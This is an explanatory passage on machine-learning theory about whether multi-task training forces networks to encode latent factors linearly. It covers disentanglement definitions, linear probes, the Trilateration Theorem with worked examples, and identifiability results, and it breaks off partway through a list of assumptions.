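# Does multi-task training force neural networks to learn linearly decodable latent factors?

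## What does it mean for a network to represent latent factors linearly?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through successive layers of numbers called activations. It is usually hard to tell by inspection what the middle layers encode. According to one line of research in machine learning and neuroscience, a network that does well on several related tasks may have to encode the hidden variables behind those tasks so simply that a weighted sum of activations recovers them. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "encode" means, and researchers use the same few terms for different things.

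### Fruit, photographs and tasks

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives the example of a shopper deciding whether a fruit is ripe. If the shopper's brain stores ripeness separately from other attributes of food, then a shopper who has learned to judge bananas should be able to judge mangos without practicing on them.

Ripeness and size are latent factors here, meaning underlying variables that help generate the data but that the learner does not observe directly. Its input is light on a retina, or pixels. The observation map is the fixed rule that turns latent factors into inputs. It is usually nonlinear, since making a mango slightly riper changes thousands of pixels at once, in ways that also depend on its size. Vafidis and colleagues assume that the map is injective, which means that no two settings of the factors produce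 the same input.

The representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces in a chosen layer of the network, usually the last one before the outputs. The readout is the map from that layer to the outputs. For a yes-or-no task, the readout computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, called the logit, and a sigmoid function converts it into a probability.

If "ripe or not" is the only task, training doesn't require the network to keep any information beyond that one answer. Multi-task learning adds an output for each extra task, with its own readout weights, and all the outputs use the same representation. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic account of why this can help. The extra tasks' labels serve as what Caruana calls an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others. They bias the shared hidden layer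 towards features that help explain more than one task. In a simulated driving problem, a network that learned to steer while also predicting eight other quantities, such as the positions of the road's edges, had 16% less steering error than the best single-task network on the same images. Caruana then shuffled the extra labels among the training examples so that they no longer matched, and the advantage disappeared on each problem tested this way.

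In another experiment, Caruana built two tasks that a network could each solve with either of two internal representations, one of which worked for both tasks. Networks trained on a single task learned either representation equally often, but networks trained on both tasks usually learned the shared one.

The name goes back to Caruana's earlier *Multitask Learning: A Knowledge-Based Source of Inductive Bias* (1993), but the idea is older. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* (Caruana, 1994) starts from Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that networks should generalise better if they learn to represent the underlying regularities of their domain. But Caruana measured accuracy, and in the 1997 paper he explicitly set aside whether what the networks had learned was intelligible. He left it to later work to determine whether the common representation contains anything like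 ripeness and size.

### Four properties

Suppose fruit varies in only two factors, ripeness r and size s, each ranging from −½ to ½, and the representation has two units with activations z₁ and z₂. Each example in the table below has the property in its own row and all the properties in the rows above it, but none of those in the rows below.

| Property | Example | Recipe for ripeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
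| Recoverable by some function | z₁ = s, z₂ = r + 4s² | z₂ − 4z₁² |
| Linearly decodable | z₁ = r + s, z₂ = s | z₁ − z₂ |
| Orthogonal | z₁ = r + s, z₂ = r − s | ½z₁ + ½z₂ |
| Axis-aligned | z₁ = 3s, z₂ = r | z₂ |

Recoverability is a weak requirement, because if the observation map is injective, the latent factors can already be recovered from the raw photograph. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of image data. The dump contains more information than the picture, but only the picture would let a person on the savannah react to the lion in time.

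Linear decodability is a real restriction. In the first row, no weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ recovers the factor, because any nonzero weight on z₂ introduces a 4s² term that no multiple of z₁ can cancel.

Two factors are represented orthogonally when their decoding directions, the lists of weights that recover each factor, are at right angles. In the linearly decodable example, the weights are (1, −1) for ripeness and (0, 1) for size, which are 135 degrees apart. In the orthogonal example, the angle is 90 degrees. According to Vafidis and colleagues, orthogonality reduces interference from other variables when a decoder reads out one of them.

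Axis alignment is a stronger condition, in which each factor has its own unit, up to reordering and rescaling. It makes the units easier for a person to inspect one at a time but makes no difference to a linear decoder.

The properties also differ in which transformations of the representation preserve them. Factors stay linearly decodable after any invertible linear transformation of the units, because the decoder can undo it. Right angles are guaranteed to be preserved only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and even a rotation generally breaks axis alignment. So a theorem that recovers the latent factors up to an invertible linear transformation, a guarantee known as linear identifiability, establishes the property in the second row of the table but doesn't settle whether the last two hold.

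### What authors mean by "disentangled"

Authors use the word "disentangled" for different properties. In machine learning it has mostly meant something close to axis alignment. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor in the learned representation. This does not require linearity, since a unit that encoded r³ for a factor r would also qualify.

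*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) found no agreed definition and proposed one. It starts from transformations that change only one aspect of the world, such as moving an object sideways or changing its colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to only one kind of transformation. A subspace may have several dimensions, and its axes may point in any direction. The formal definition also does not require the subspaces to be at right angles to each other, so the linearly decodable example in the table seems to qualify. Under this definition, no representation can disentangle the three axes of rotation, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order.

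Higgins and colleagues also noted that researchers all agreed a single dimension should represent at most one factor, but disagreed about whether one factor could be spread over several dimensions and whether a linear map should be enough to decode the factors.

Neuroscientists tend to use the word "abstract", which Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, treat as their field's term for what machine learning calls "disentangled". However, their measurements ignore individual units, and they regard axis alignment as a special case. They point out that a representation can generalise perfectly even if no neuron encodes only one factor, although it would fail many machine-learning metrics. Vafidis and colleagues call a representation abstract if it encodes the factors linearly and at roughly right angles,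 and disentangled if it encodes them at right angles, linearly or not. They want both fields to stop requiring axis alignment.

The network with z₁ = r + s and z₂ = r − s is therefore disentangled by the definition of Vafidis and colleagues but entangled by the intuition that Locatello and colleagues describe. Numerical scores do not remove this ambiguity. Locatello and colleagues compared six metrics and found that five tended to rank models similarly, to a degree that varied with the data set. The sixth, Modularity, did not fit this pattern. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the study, adds that the metrics differ systematically in their estimates.

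### Probes and held-out regions

Researchers test whether a factor is linearly decodable by fitting a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it inputs with known factor values, record the activations in some layer, and fit a weighted sum of those activations, plus a constant, to predict the factor's value. For a categorical factor, they fit a linear classifier instead.

Alain and Bengio, who introduced these probes, compared them to thermometers because a probe has its own trainable parameters but doesn't influence the network it measures. They trained probes at many points in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of each image. The error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the input pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. It fell because information about the class became easier for a linear classifier to use. The amount of information cannot have increased,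 since each layer receives only the output of the previous one. Researchers now use the same procedure on large language models. As *LPASS* (2025) describes, they typically put a probe after each layer and train it to predict a simple characteristic, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Given enough activations to draw on, it may overfit, a risk that Alain and Bengio discuss. Ordinary cross-validation guards against this by fitting the probe on a random part of the data and scoring it on the rest. But it does not catch a representation that is little more than a lookup table. For example, a representation could have 100 units, one for each combination of ten levels of ripeness and ten sizes, with each unit active only for its own combination. A probe that gives every unit a weight equal to the ripeness of its combination will be right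 about every fruit, including fruit in photographs it has never seen. Fitting the same probe only on small fruit exposes the problem. The units for large fruit are inactive throughout the fitting, so the data never determine their weights, and the probe's output for a large mango has nothing to do with its ripeness.

The held-out-region test exploits this by fitting a linear decoder on one part of the latent space and scoring it on a part not used for fitting. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a test of this kind to define abstraction in recordings from monkeys, requiring decoders to generalise to new task conditions. Johnston and Fusi split the latent space in half and use two versions of the test. In one, they fit a classifier for a new category on the first half and test it on the second, which checks the coarse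 layout of the factors. In the other, they fit a regression for the value of a factor, and even small distortions lower the score. Vafidis and colleagues use the regression version with two factors, fitting on three quadrants and testing on the fourth.

Johnston and Fusi also applied the test to a representation that should fail it. They turned five latent factors into a deliberately tangled code with an effective dimensionality of nearly 200, in which each stimulus activated about 4% of the units. Linear decoders did well in the half of the latent space used for fitting but far worse in the other half. In a perfectly linear representation the two scores would be equal, because the same weighted sum is correct everywhere.

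The held-out region is new to the decoder but normally not to the network, which may have trained on the entire latent space. A good score is also no evidence that the network represents the factors along orthogonal directions, since a representation with z₁ = r + s and z₂ = s would get a perfect score.

### Why unlabelled data do not settle the matter

Locatello and colleagues proved that a network cannot, in general, find the latent factors that generate data from the data alone. In the 2010s researchers had tried to do this mostly with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, with extra penalties meant to make those numbers statistically independent. The theorem covers any two or more statistically independent factors with a probability density. For such factors, infinitely many one-to-one maps of the latent space onto itself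 mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution unchanged.

The easiest case is normally distributed factors. Let r and s be independent standard normal variables, and set u = (r + s)/√2 and v = (r − s)/√2. Then u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A world whose true factors were u and v, with the observation map adjusted to match, would yield the same photographs with the same frequencies. Photographs alone therefore cannot determine which pair is the true one, and a representation that is axis-aligned with one pair mixes the other.

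This swap removes only axis alignment, because u and v are still linear in r and s and still at right angles. A different swap can remove linear decodability too. Rotating each point (r, s) about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged, but it turns the straight lines of equal ripeness into spirals, so no weighted sum of the new coordinates gives back r.

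Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that unsupervised disentanglement could work in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias can exploit, but their experiments were discouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image data sets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The experiments cover one family of models on fairly simple images, but the theorem does not depend on the model family or the images. The theorem and the experiments are both reasons to use some form of supervision.

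Task labels are weak supervision. "Ripe" does not give the degree of ripeness, and a label such as "worth buying", which depends on both ripeness and size, does not give either factor separately. Labels can still rule out some of the alternatives that photographs leave open. Suppose the boundary between the two answers is a straight line in terms of r and s. The labels are then evidence against the spiral transformation, which bends that line, but they cannot exclude the swap to u and v, which keeps it straight. This suggests that tasks might determine the factors only up to a linear transformation. Johnston and Fusi had experimental evidence that multi-task training produces representations of this sort, and Vafidis and colleagues proved a theorem about optimal classifiers.

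Let x be the vector of D latent factors and f the observation map, so that the network receives f(x), possibly with noise. There are N tasks. Task i has a weight vector cᵢ and a threshold bᵢ, and its correct answer is 1 if cᵢ·x > bᵢ and 0 otherwise. The weight vectors, stacked as rows, form the N by D task matrix C. The network computes a representation z and uses it to produce all N answers. The question is whether, for every network whose answers are as good as the inputs allow, there must be a fixed matrix A and a constant vector a such that Az + a equals x, or the best available estimate of x, for every value of x. This includes networks that no ordinary training run would ever produce. The claim that the networks people actually train tend to have such an A is separate and weaker.

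## Why would competence at several tasks pin down the latent factors?

A well-judged probability carries much more information about a fruit's ripeness than a plain yes or no. If a careful buyer gives a fruit a 55% chance of being ripe, it is probably close to the dividing line, and at 99% it is probably well past it. In slides for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Vafidis and colleagues reduce their theorem to two steps. Each task's probability corresponds to a distance from that task's boundary, and enough distances identify a point.

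### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a buyer has to judge a crate of mangos from t photographs, each of a different mango. The average ripeness and size of the fruit in the crate make up the latent vector x, and every mango departs a little from the average. For each task, such as deciding whether the crate is ripe enough to sell, the network has to output the probability that the answer is yes. In these terms, Vafidis and colleagues assume the following:

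- The observations are repeated and noisy. The mango in photograph j has latent values X(j) = x + σε(j), where the entries of ε(j) are independent standard normal variables and σ is greater than zero.
- The noise comes before the observation map. The network receives f(X(1)), …, f(X(t)), and f is injective.
- The task boundaries are flat in latent space, and each weight vector cᵢ has length 1.
- The tasks span the latent space, so there are at least D of them and C has rank D.
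- The outputs are optimal. For every task, the network's output equals the true posterior probability of yes, given all t photographs.

Optimality in this sense is a much stronger condition than accuracy. A network that outputs 0.9 whenever "yes" is more likely, and 0.1 otherwise, makes as few mistakes as an optimal one, but its outputs show only which side of each boundary is more likely. The condition is still natural for trained networks, even though their labels are only yes or no, because the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is lowest on average when the outputs equal the posterior probabilities.

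There are no conditions on the architecture or on how the network came by its competence. Under these assumptions, the representation must contain μ, the maximum likelihood estimate of x, which is the value of x that makes the observations most probable. If the outputs come from a sigmoid, μ is also approximately linearly decodable. (A corollary about large numbers of random tasks concerns orthogonality.)

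The theorem assumes that noise enters before the observation map. In the crate example, the noise is variation among the mangos themselves, and the theorem doesn't cover grain in the photographs, which comes later. Vafidis and colleagues compare the latent space to a sheet of paper that the observation map crumples into a ball. Noise before the crumpling moves a point along the sheet, but later noise can push it off the sheet and onto a neighbouring fold, which may be far away on the flattened sheet. Two quite different crates could then produce the same observation. The researchers suggest that the theorem should still hold if the later noise is small compared with the spacing and curvature of the folds, but they offer this only as a loose bound.

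They take a similar view of curved task boundaries. If a boundary bends gently compared with the size of the noise, it looks flat from nearby, so the argument should carry over locally. They leave open which sets of curved boundaries are enough to determine x.

### From probabilities to distances

The proof first eliminates the observation map f. Since f is injective, the photographs in principle determine the latent values X(1), …, X(t) exactly. The true posterior is therefore the same given the photographs as given the latent values, so an optimal network must produce the same outputs as if it had received the latent values directly. This step does not address how hard it is to learn to invert f, because the proof assumes the network is optimal.

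With Gaussian noise, μ is the average of X(1), …, X(t). If every value of x was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for x is a Gaussian centred on μ, with a standard deviation of σ/√t in every direction. This is the standard error of the estimate, and it shrinks as the number of photographs grows.

Now take one task, with weight vector c and threshold b. Let k = c·μ − b. Because c has length 1, k is the distance from μ to the task boundary, with a plus sign on the yes side and a minus sign on the no side. The probability of yes is the share of the cloud on the yes side. The cloud is round, so only its spread at right angles to the boundary matters, and that spread is σ/√t whichever way the boundary runs. Hence

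P(yes) = Φ(k√t/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An estimate exactly on the boundary gives a probability of one half. One standard error past the boundary gives 0.84, and two give 0.977.

Φ is strictly increasing, so the relation also works backwards:

k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(P(yes)).

Anyone who knows σ, t and the correct probability can calculate how far the estimate lies from the boundary.

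The proof treats all points in latent space as equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), but Vafidis and colleagues define the problem with each factor drawn uniformly from the interval between −½ and ½. The edge of that interval cuts off part of the cloud, so Φ(k√t/σ) is only approximately the right probability. The error is tiny in the middle of the range and modest near the edges. For example, with σ = 0.2, t = 20, an estimate of 0.45 and a boundary at 0.4, the formula gives 0.87 but the true probability is 0.85. Inverting Φ on the true probability gives a distance of 0.046 instead of 0.050.

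### From distances to a point

Each task contributes one linear equation, cᵢ·μ = kᵢ + bᵢ. Stacking them gives

Cμ = k + b,

where k and b are now vectors with one entry per task. If C has rank D, only one μ satisfies all the equations, and the standard least-squares formula finds it:

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(k + b).

Vafidis and colleagues call this the Trilateration Theorem, after the method a phone uses to find its position from its distances to several cell towers. The version with boundaries is simpler, because on a flat map the signed distances to two non-parallel lines leave only one possible position. Distances to two towers generally leave two, since two circles cross twice.

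This completes the exact part of the proof. The network's outputs determine μ, and the representation determines the outputs, so the representation determines μ. Two sets of photographs with different averages can never lead to the same activations. The average is also a sufficient statistic for Gaussian noise, so it holds all the information the photographs contain about x. An optimal network must therefore keep all the available information about two continuous quantities, even though its two yes-or-no tasks provide only two bits of labels per crate. Vafidis and colleagues point out in a footnote that the network need not calculate μ as a separate step on the way to its answers.

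Nothing so far involves linearity. The function that takes the probabilities back to μ contains Φ⁻¹, which is far from linear.

### A worked example

Suppose the two latent factors are ripeness (x₁) and size (x₂), with σ = 0.2 and t = 20. The standard error is then 0.2/√20, or about 0.0447. The two tasks have boundaries at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so C is the identity matrix and both thresholds are zero. Suppose also that the photographs average to μ = (0.05, −0.03).

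The estimate is 0.05/0.0447 = 1.118 standard errors above the first boundary, so an optimal network's first output is Φ(1.118) = 0.868. It is 0.671 standard errors below the second boundary, so the second output is Φ(−0.671) = 0.251. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each output and multiplying by 0.0447 recovers the estimate's signed distances from the two boundaries, 0.05 and −0.03.

Size can be recovered even if no task depends on it alone. The second task could instead depend equally on both factors, such as judging whether the crate is worth buying, with the decision boundary at x₁ + x₂ = 0. The estimate lies (0.05 − 0.03)/√2 = 0.0141 from this boundary, and the correct probability is 0.624. Inverting Φ recovers that distance, and multiplying it by √2 gives x₁ + x₂ = 0.02. The first task has already given x₁ = 0.05, so x₂ = −0.03.

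### Where the sigmoid comes in

The networks in question don't use Φ to produce their outputs. They compute a logit ℓ for each task and pass it through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). The two functions have nearly the same S shape. Vafidis and colleagues stretched one to fit the other and found that the sigmoid of ℓ is close to Φ(0.5886ℓ), with an average error of 0.0039 in the probability for logits between −10 and 10. If the two were equal, Φ⁻¹ would cancel the sigmoid and leave

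k ≈ 0.5886 (σ/√t) ℓ.

Each distance would be proportional to a logit. Since μ is a linear function of the distances plus a constant, it would also be a linear function of the logits plus a constant, which is the theorem's second conclusion.

In the worked example, the exact logits are 1.885 and −1.092. Multiplying each by 0.5886 × 0.0447 = 0.0263 gives (0.050, −0.029), while the true estimate is (0.05, −0.03). If the worth-buying task replaces the second task, the same procedure gives (0.050, −0.031).

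The constant is partly a matter of choice. In *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009) minimised the largest error instead of the average squared error. This gave a constant of 1.702, whose reciprocal is 0.5875, and a largest error in the probability of 0.0095. For networks with a tanh readout, Vafidis and colleagues use a constant equivalent to about 0.551 on the same scale. Very close to a boundary, the exact value would be 0.627.

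The factor σ/√t also means that the right decoder weights depend on the number of observations. A decoder designed for 20 photographs would need weights twice as large for 5. "Linearly decodable" therefore applies either to a fixed number of observations or to a network that rescales its activations as observations accumulate.

### How linear is the decoding?

Both estimates in the worked example lie close to their boundaries, where the approximation is good. Vafidis and colleagues do not work out how accurate it is farther away, but this follows directly from their formulas. For the same σ = 0.2 and t = 20, the table gives the logit an optimal network must produce at various distances from a boundary, and the distance the linear formula recovers from that logit.

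| True distance | Correct probability | Exact logit | Distance by the linear formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.868 | 1.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.987 | 4.36 | 0.115 |
| 0.15 | 0.9996 | 7.83 | 0.206 |
| 0.25 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 18.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 65.8 | 1.73 |

At a distance of 0.25, halfway from the centre of the latent space to its edge, the formula is off by nearly a factor of two. At the edge, it gives 1.73 for a latent factor that never exceeds 0.5. Inverting Φ would still give the exact distance in every row.

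The problem arises far from a boundary, where the normal probability of being on the wrong side falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), with z the distance in standard errors. The sigmoid's probability falls only as e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the magnitude of the logit, so the logit has to grow roughly as the square of the distance to match the normal curve.

A large error in the logit can leave the probability almost unchanged. At a distance of 0.25, the linear approximation gives a logit of 9.5 instead of the correct 18.3, yet the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. Bowling and colleagues warn that the logistic distribution has longer tails than the normal, and they improve the fit by adding a cubic term to the logit, which reduces the largest error in the probability to 0.00014. But at the same distance, their improved formula gives a logit of 21.3, which is too high.

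So the strict version of the claim is false. A network whose last hidden layer consists of just the two exact logits from the worked example is optimal and satisfies every assumption of the theorem, but no weighted sum of its activations plus a constant equals μ for every μ. The proof does establish that μ becomes linear after one fixed correction to each logit. Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the noise and the readout stretches some regions of the representation and compresses others. They consider this harmless because it involves no cutting or gluing. The distortion does preserve the topology, but a linear decoder can't undo it.

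How much it matters in practice depends partly on the amount of evidence. More evidence makes the estimate more accurate but its encoding in the logits less linear. With a single photograph instead of 20, the standard error is 0.2, and the linear formula returns 0.251 for a distance of 0.25.

How the decoder gets its weights also matters. A linear probe doesn't have to use the constant 0.5886. If x₁ is spread evenly between −½ and ½, the best straight line from the exact logit of the first task to x₁ explains about 96% of the variance, even though the true relationship is curved. A linear probe does worse on the held-out-region test, where a line fitted only to crates with positive x₁ puts a crate at −0.25 at about −0.05.

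Extra boundaries can also help in a way the closed formula doesn't capture. Suppose two tasks have boundaries at x₁ = −0.3 and x₁ = 0.3. Between them, one logit grows increasingly fast as the other flattens out, so the bends cancel in the sum. The sum of the two exact logits is 15.3 at x₁ = 0.05, 30.7 at 0.10 and 77.2 at 0.25, which is very nearly 307 times x₁ throughout. A probe that divides the sum by 307 would be accurate to within about 1% at these points. The theorem's formula, with its fixed constant, would return 1.02 at x₁ = 0.25. Tasks with well-spread boundaries may therefore make the factors much more linearly decodable than the theorem's argument for linearity suggests, though the proof doesn't show this.

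It is also doubtful that real networks produce such extreme logits. At a distance of 0.25, the true answer contradicts the likelier one about once in 90 million trials. Vafidis and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on 1.6 million trials in all, so the data could hardly have taught the networks the difference between a logit of 12 and one of 18. This cuts both ways. It may keep the logits closer to a straight line, but it also means that near-optimal performance doesn't guarantee the right distances. A network that outputs 0.9999 where the correct probability is 0.99999999 pays almost nothing in cross-entropy loss. Inverting Φ would place its estimate 0.17 from the boundary instead of 0.25. (A separate corollary deals with imperfect classifiers under particular assumptions about their errors.)

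### Why the proof needs noise

If σ is zero, a single photograph reveals x exactly, and the correct probability for every task is 0 or 1. So a crate barely past the boundary has the same correct output as a crate far past it. The formula for k is also undefined, because it multiplies a standard error of zero by an infinite Φ⁻¹.

The representation can then collapse without loss of performance. With boundaries at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, a network could use just four activation patterns, one for each quadrant, and answer every question correctly. Two crates with the same x₂ would produce identical activations even if one had x₁ = 0.1 and the other x₁ = 0.4. More tasks would divide the latent space into smaller cells, but no finite number would force the network to distinguish two points in the same cell.

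Noise rules this out because it makes the correct output a specific probability between 0 and 1. If that probability is 0.868, an output of 0.95 is wrong, so the logit has to be 1.885.

Without noise, no logit is optimal. If some boundary separates the yeses from the noes perfectly, a network can always reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep-learning theory, explains that for linear classifiers the loss then has no finite minimiser and the weights grow without limit during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. So noise-free training may still favour orderly solutions, but that would be a result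 about gradient descent, and the multi-task theorem is meant to cover every optimal network, however it was found.

This is also why networks don't necessarily need noise in practice, even though the proof requires it. Johnston and Fusi trained networks without noise and still obtained abstract representations. But Vafidis and colleagues report that a recurrent network trained without input noise failed to develop the continuous two-dimensional memory that their other networks had.

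The uncertainty can also be in the tasks rather than the input. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies uncertain tasks whose latent factors are categories, such as colour or shape, and the network receives an undistorted function of those factors. Suppose 80% of the fruit from one orchard is ripe and 20% of the fruit from another is, and the task is to give the probability that a fruit came from the first. Seeing that the fruit is ripe multiplies the odds by four, which adds ln 4 to the logit. If the orchards also differ in the sizes or colours of their fruit, independently of ripeness, each of those observations adds its own fixed amount.

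The correct logit is then exactly a weighted sum of indicators for the categories, with no normal curve to approximate. If the matrix of these weights has full rank, Gutheil and colleagues can recover the categories from the logits by the same least-squares formula, and the decoding is strictly linear. Graded answers are therefore enough in this setting when the matrix has full rank, even without noise in the observations.

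### Other kinds of noise

Vafidis and colleagues argue that the proof doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The step from probabilities to distances needs an invertible cumulative distribution function, which many distributions have. They list the exponential power family and elliptical distributions, including the multivariate t and Laplace distributions.

The argument extends easily to Gaussian noise that is larger in some directions than in others. If the noise has a full-rank covariance matrix Σ, the correct probability becomes Φ(k√t/√(cᵀΣc)). Each task then has its own standard error, so the decoder needs a different scale for each logit. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

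For other distributions, invertibility isn't enough once there are several observations. With Gaussian noise and known σ, the posterior has the same width on every trial, no matter how far apart the observations are. With Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, the width depends on the particular observations. For example, with one latent factor, a boundary at zero, a noise scale of 0.1 and two observations both at 0.05, the correct probability of yes is 0.82. It is also 0.82 if the observations are at −0.042 and 0.358, although their midpoint is then 0.158. An optimal network can give the same output in both cases, so that output does not determine the midpoint.

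Vafidis and colleagues also state that the posterior under t-distributed noise is itself a t-distribution. That is true for a single observation with a flat prior but not in general for several, because the product of t densities is not another t density. The extensions therefore work for one observation and probably work approximately for many, since posteriors tend towards a normal shape as data accumulate. For numbers of observations in between, one would need more tasks or another way to determine the width.

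The noise distribution also affects how linear the decoding is. After one observation with logistic noise at right angles to the boundary, the logit is exactly proportional to the distance. With Laplace noise, the logit approaches a straight line far from the boundary. With t-distributed noise, it grows only logarithmically, so the linear formula would eventually underestimate distances instead of overestimating them. These differences may be slight in trained networks. When Vafidis and colleagues switched to Gumbel noise, which is asymmetric, the median score on the held-out-region test fell only from 0.96 to 0.95.

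### From the logits to the hidden layer

In the proof, the "latent state" is the vector of logits that feeds directly into the sigmoid, with one entry for each task. But researchers probing a network usually record a hidden layer, and the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues had 64 hidden units regardless of the number of tasks.

If the readout is linear, the gap is easy to close. Let z be the hidden activations and W the readout matrix, so that the logits are Wz, leaving out any constant. Substituting this into the approximate formula gives

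μ ≈ 0.5886 (σ/√t) (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀWz + (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀb.

A linear function of a linear function is linear, so μ is as linearly decodable from the hidden layer as from the logits. Gutheil and colleagues make the same substitution in their exact version.

If several nonlinear layers separate z from the logits, the conclusion no longer follows. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves that, with no restriction on the readout, task performance can't distinguish any representation from a version scrambled by a one-to-one function that is the same for every input. A new readout can unscramble the representation and then do what the old readout did, which gives exactly the same answers.

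The hidden layer could then encode μ in a form that a nonlinear readout can decode but a linear probe cannot, as in the first example in the table of four properties. The theorem would still apply to the final logits.

Meng and colleagues also give a condition under which scrambling makes no difference to a restricted set of readouts. Combining any readout in the set with the scrambling function, or with its inverse, must yield another readout in the set. Linear readouts meet this condition when the scrambling is an invertible linear map, so even a linear readout leaves the representation free to mix the factors linearly.

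A linear readout also constrains only the part of the hidden layer that it uses. If some pattern of activation has no effect on the logits, the network can add any amount of it to z, varying with x in any way, without changing its answers. The decoder in the formula above depends on z only through W, so these additions don't change its output either. The rest of the hidden layer and all earlier layers can be arbitrarily tangled.

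## Do other theorems reach the same conclusion?

The trilateration argument implies that the latent factors are almost linearly decodable, but the relationship bends far from each task's boundary. Later theorems about networks with linear readouts remove the bend by assuming that the correct logits for the data are exactly linear in the latent factors. With that assumption, the rest of the proof takes only a few lines.

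### The shared algebra

Let x be the vector of D latent factors, z(x) the representation that the network produces for it, W the readout matrix and C the task matrix. Suppose that the correct logits are Cx, leaving out constants, and that the network matches them everywhere:

W z(x) = C x for every x.

If C has rank D, multiplying both sides by (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ gives

(CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀW z(x) = x.

The matrix in front of z(x) is the same for every input, so it is a linear decoder. The first equation also restricts the representation itself. Let W⁺ be the pseudoinverse of W, so that W⁺W keeps the part of z that affects the logits and removes the rest. Then

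z(x) = W⁺C x + ν(x), where W ν(x) = 0.

The first term is linear in the factors. The second doesn't affect the readout's output and can vary with x in any way.

The argument needs one small change for a softmax readout. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so matching probabilities only guarantees that the differences between logits match. The starting point is therefore (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z(x) = (cᵢ − cⱼ)·x for every pair of classes, where wᵢ and cᵢ are the rows of W and C for class i. At least D + 1 classes are needed to get D independent differences.

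The hard part is justifying the first equation, which requires explaining why the correct logits should be linear in the factors and showing that the network reaches those logits. The equation also determines which factors the network recovers. If the correct logits were linear in r³ instead of ripeness r, the same algebra would make r³ linearly decodable, and a network with no spare units would have no linear decoder for r. Under these theorems, the network therefore recovers whichever variables make the log-odds linear, which may not be the ones a person would name.

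### Two networks that agree with each other

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses this algebra without any latent factors. It compares two networks that each turn an input into M activations and each possible answer into a vector of M numbers. The logit for an answer is the dot product of the activations and that answer's vector. In an ordinary classifier, the answer vectors are the rows of the readout matrix.

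If both networks give the same probabilities for every input, their log-odds between any two answers also agree. Roeder and colleagues pick M pairs of answers and put the differences between the answer vectors into a matrix, L for the first network and L′ for the second. The networks' representations z and z′ then satisfy L′ᵀz′ = Lᵀz. If both matrices are invertible, z′ = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀz, so each representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other.

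Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition. To meet it, a classifier needs at least M + 1 classes. They consider the condition mild because randomly initialised weights are almost never linearly dependent by chance. But it can fail for an ordinary image classifier. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units before its readout, so it would need at least 2,049 classes, while ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is usually used with 1,000. The family of models also includes language models such as GPT-3, which choose among thousands of possible next tokens.

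In one demonstration, Roeder and colleagues trained two copies of a word-embedding model with two-dimensional representations. The two sets of points looked different, but a fitted linear transformation lined them up. They also report that representations aligned more closely with more data, larger networks and longer training.

Two networks can have matching representations that both encode ripeness nonlinearly. If each had one unit equal to s and another equal to r + 4s², their representations would match perfectly, but r could not be linearly decoded from either. We can draw a conclusion about the latent factors only if one of the two "networks" is the process that generates the labels, with x itself as its representation.

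### Tasks with numerical answers

Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, take this step for multi-task regression, where the labels are numbers. A label might be the price of a fruit, if the price is a weighted sum of ripeness and size. The first stage of their method relies on these assumptions:

- The target of each task is a weighted sum of the D latent factors, plus Gaussian noise with a fixed variance.
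- At least D tasks have linearly independent weight vectors, so C has rank D.
- The representation has exactly D units, and each task has its own linear readout, or head.
- The values that the factors take span the whole latent space.
- Training reaches the best possible fit.

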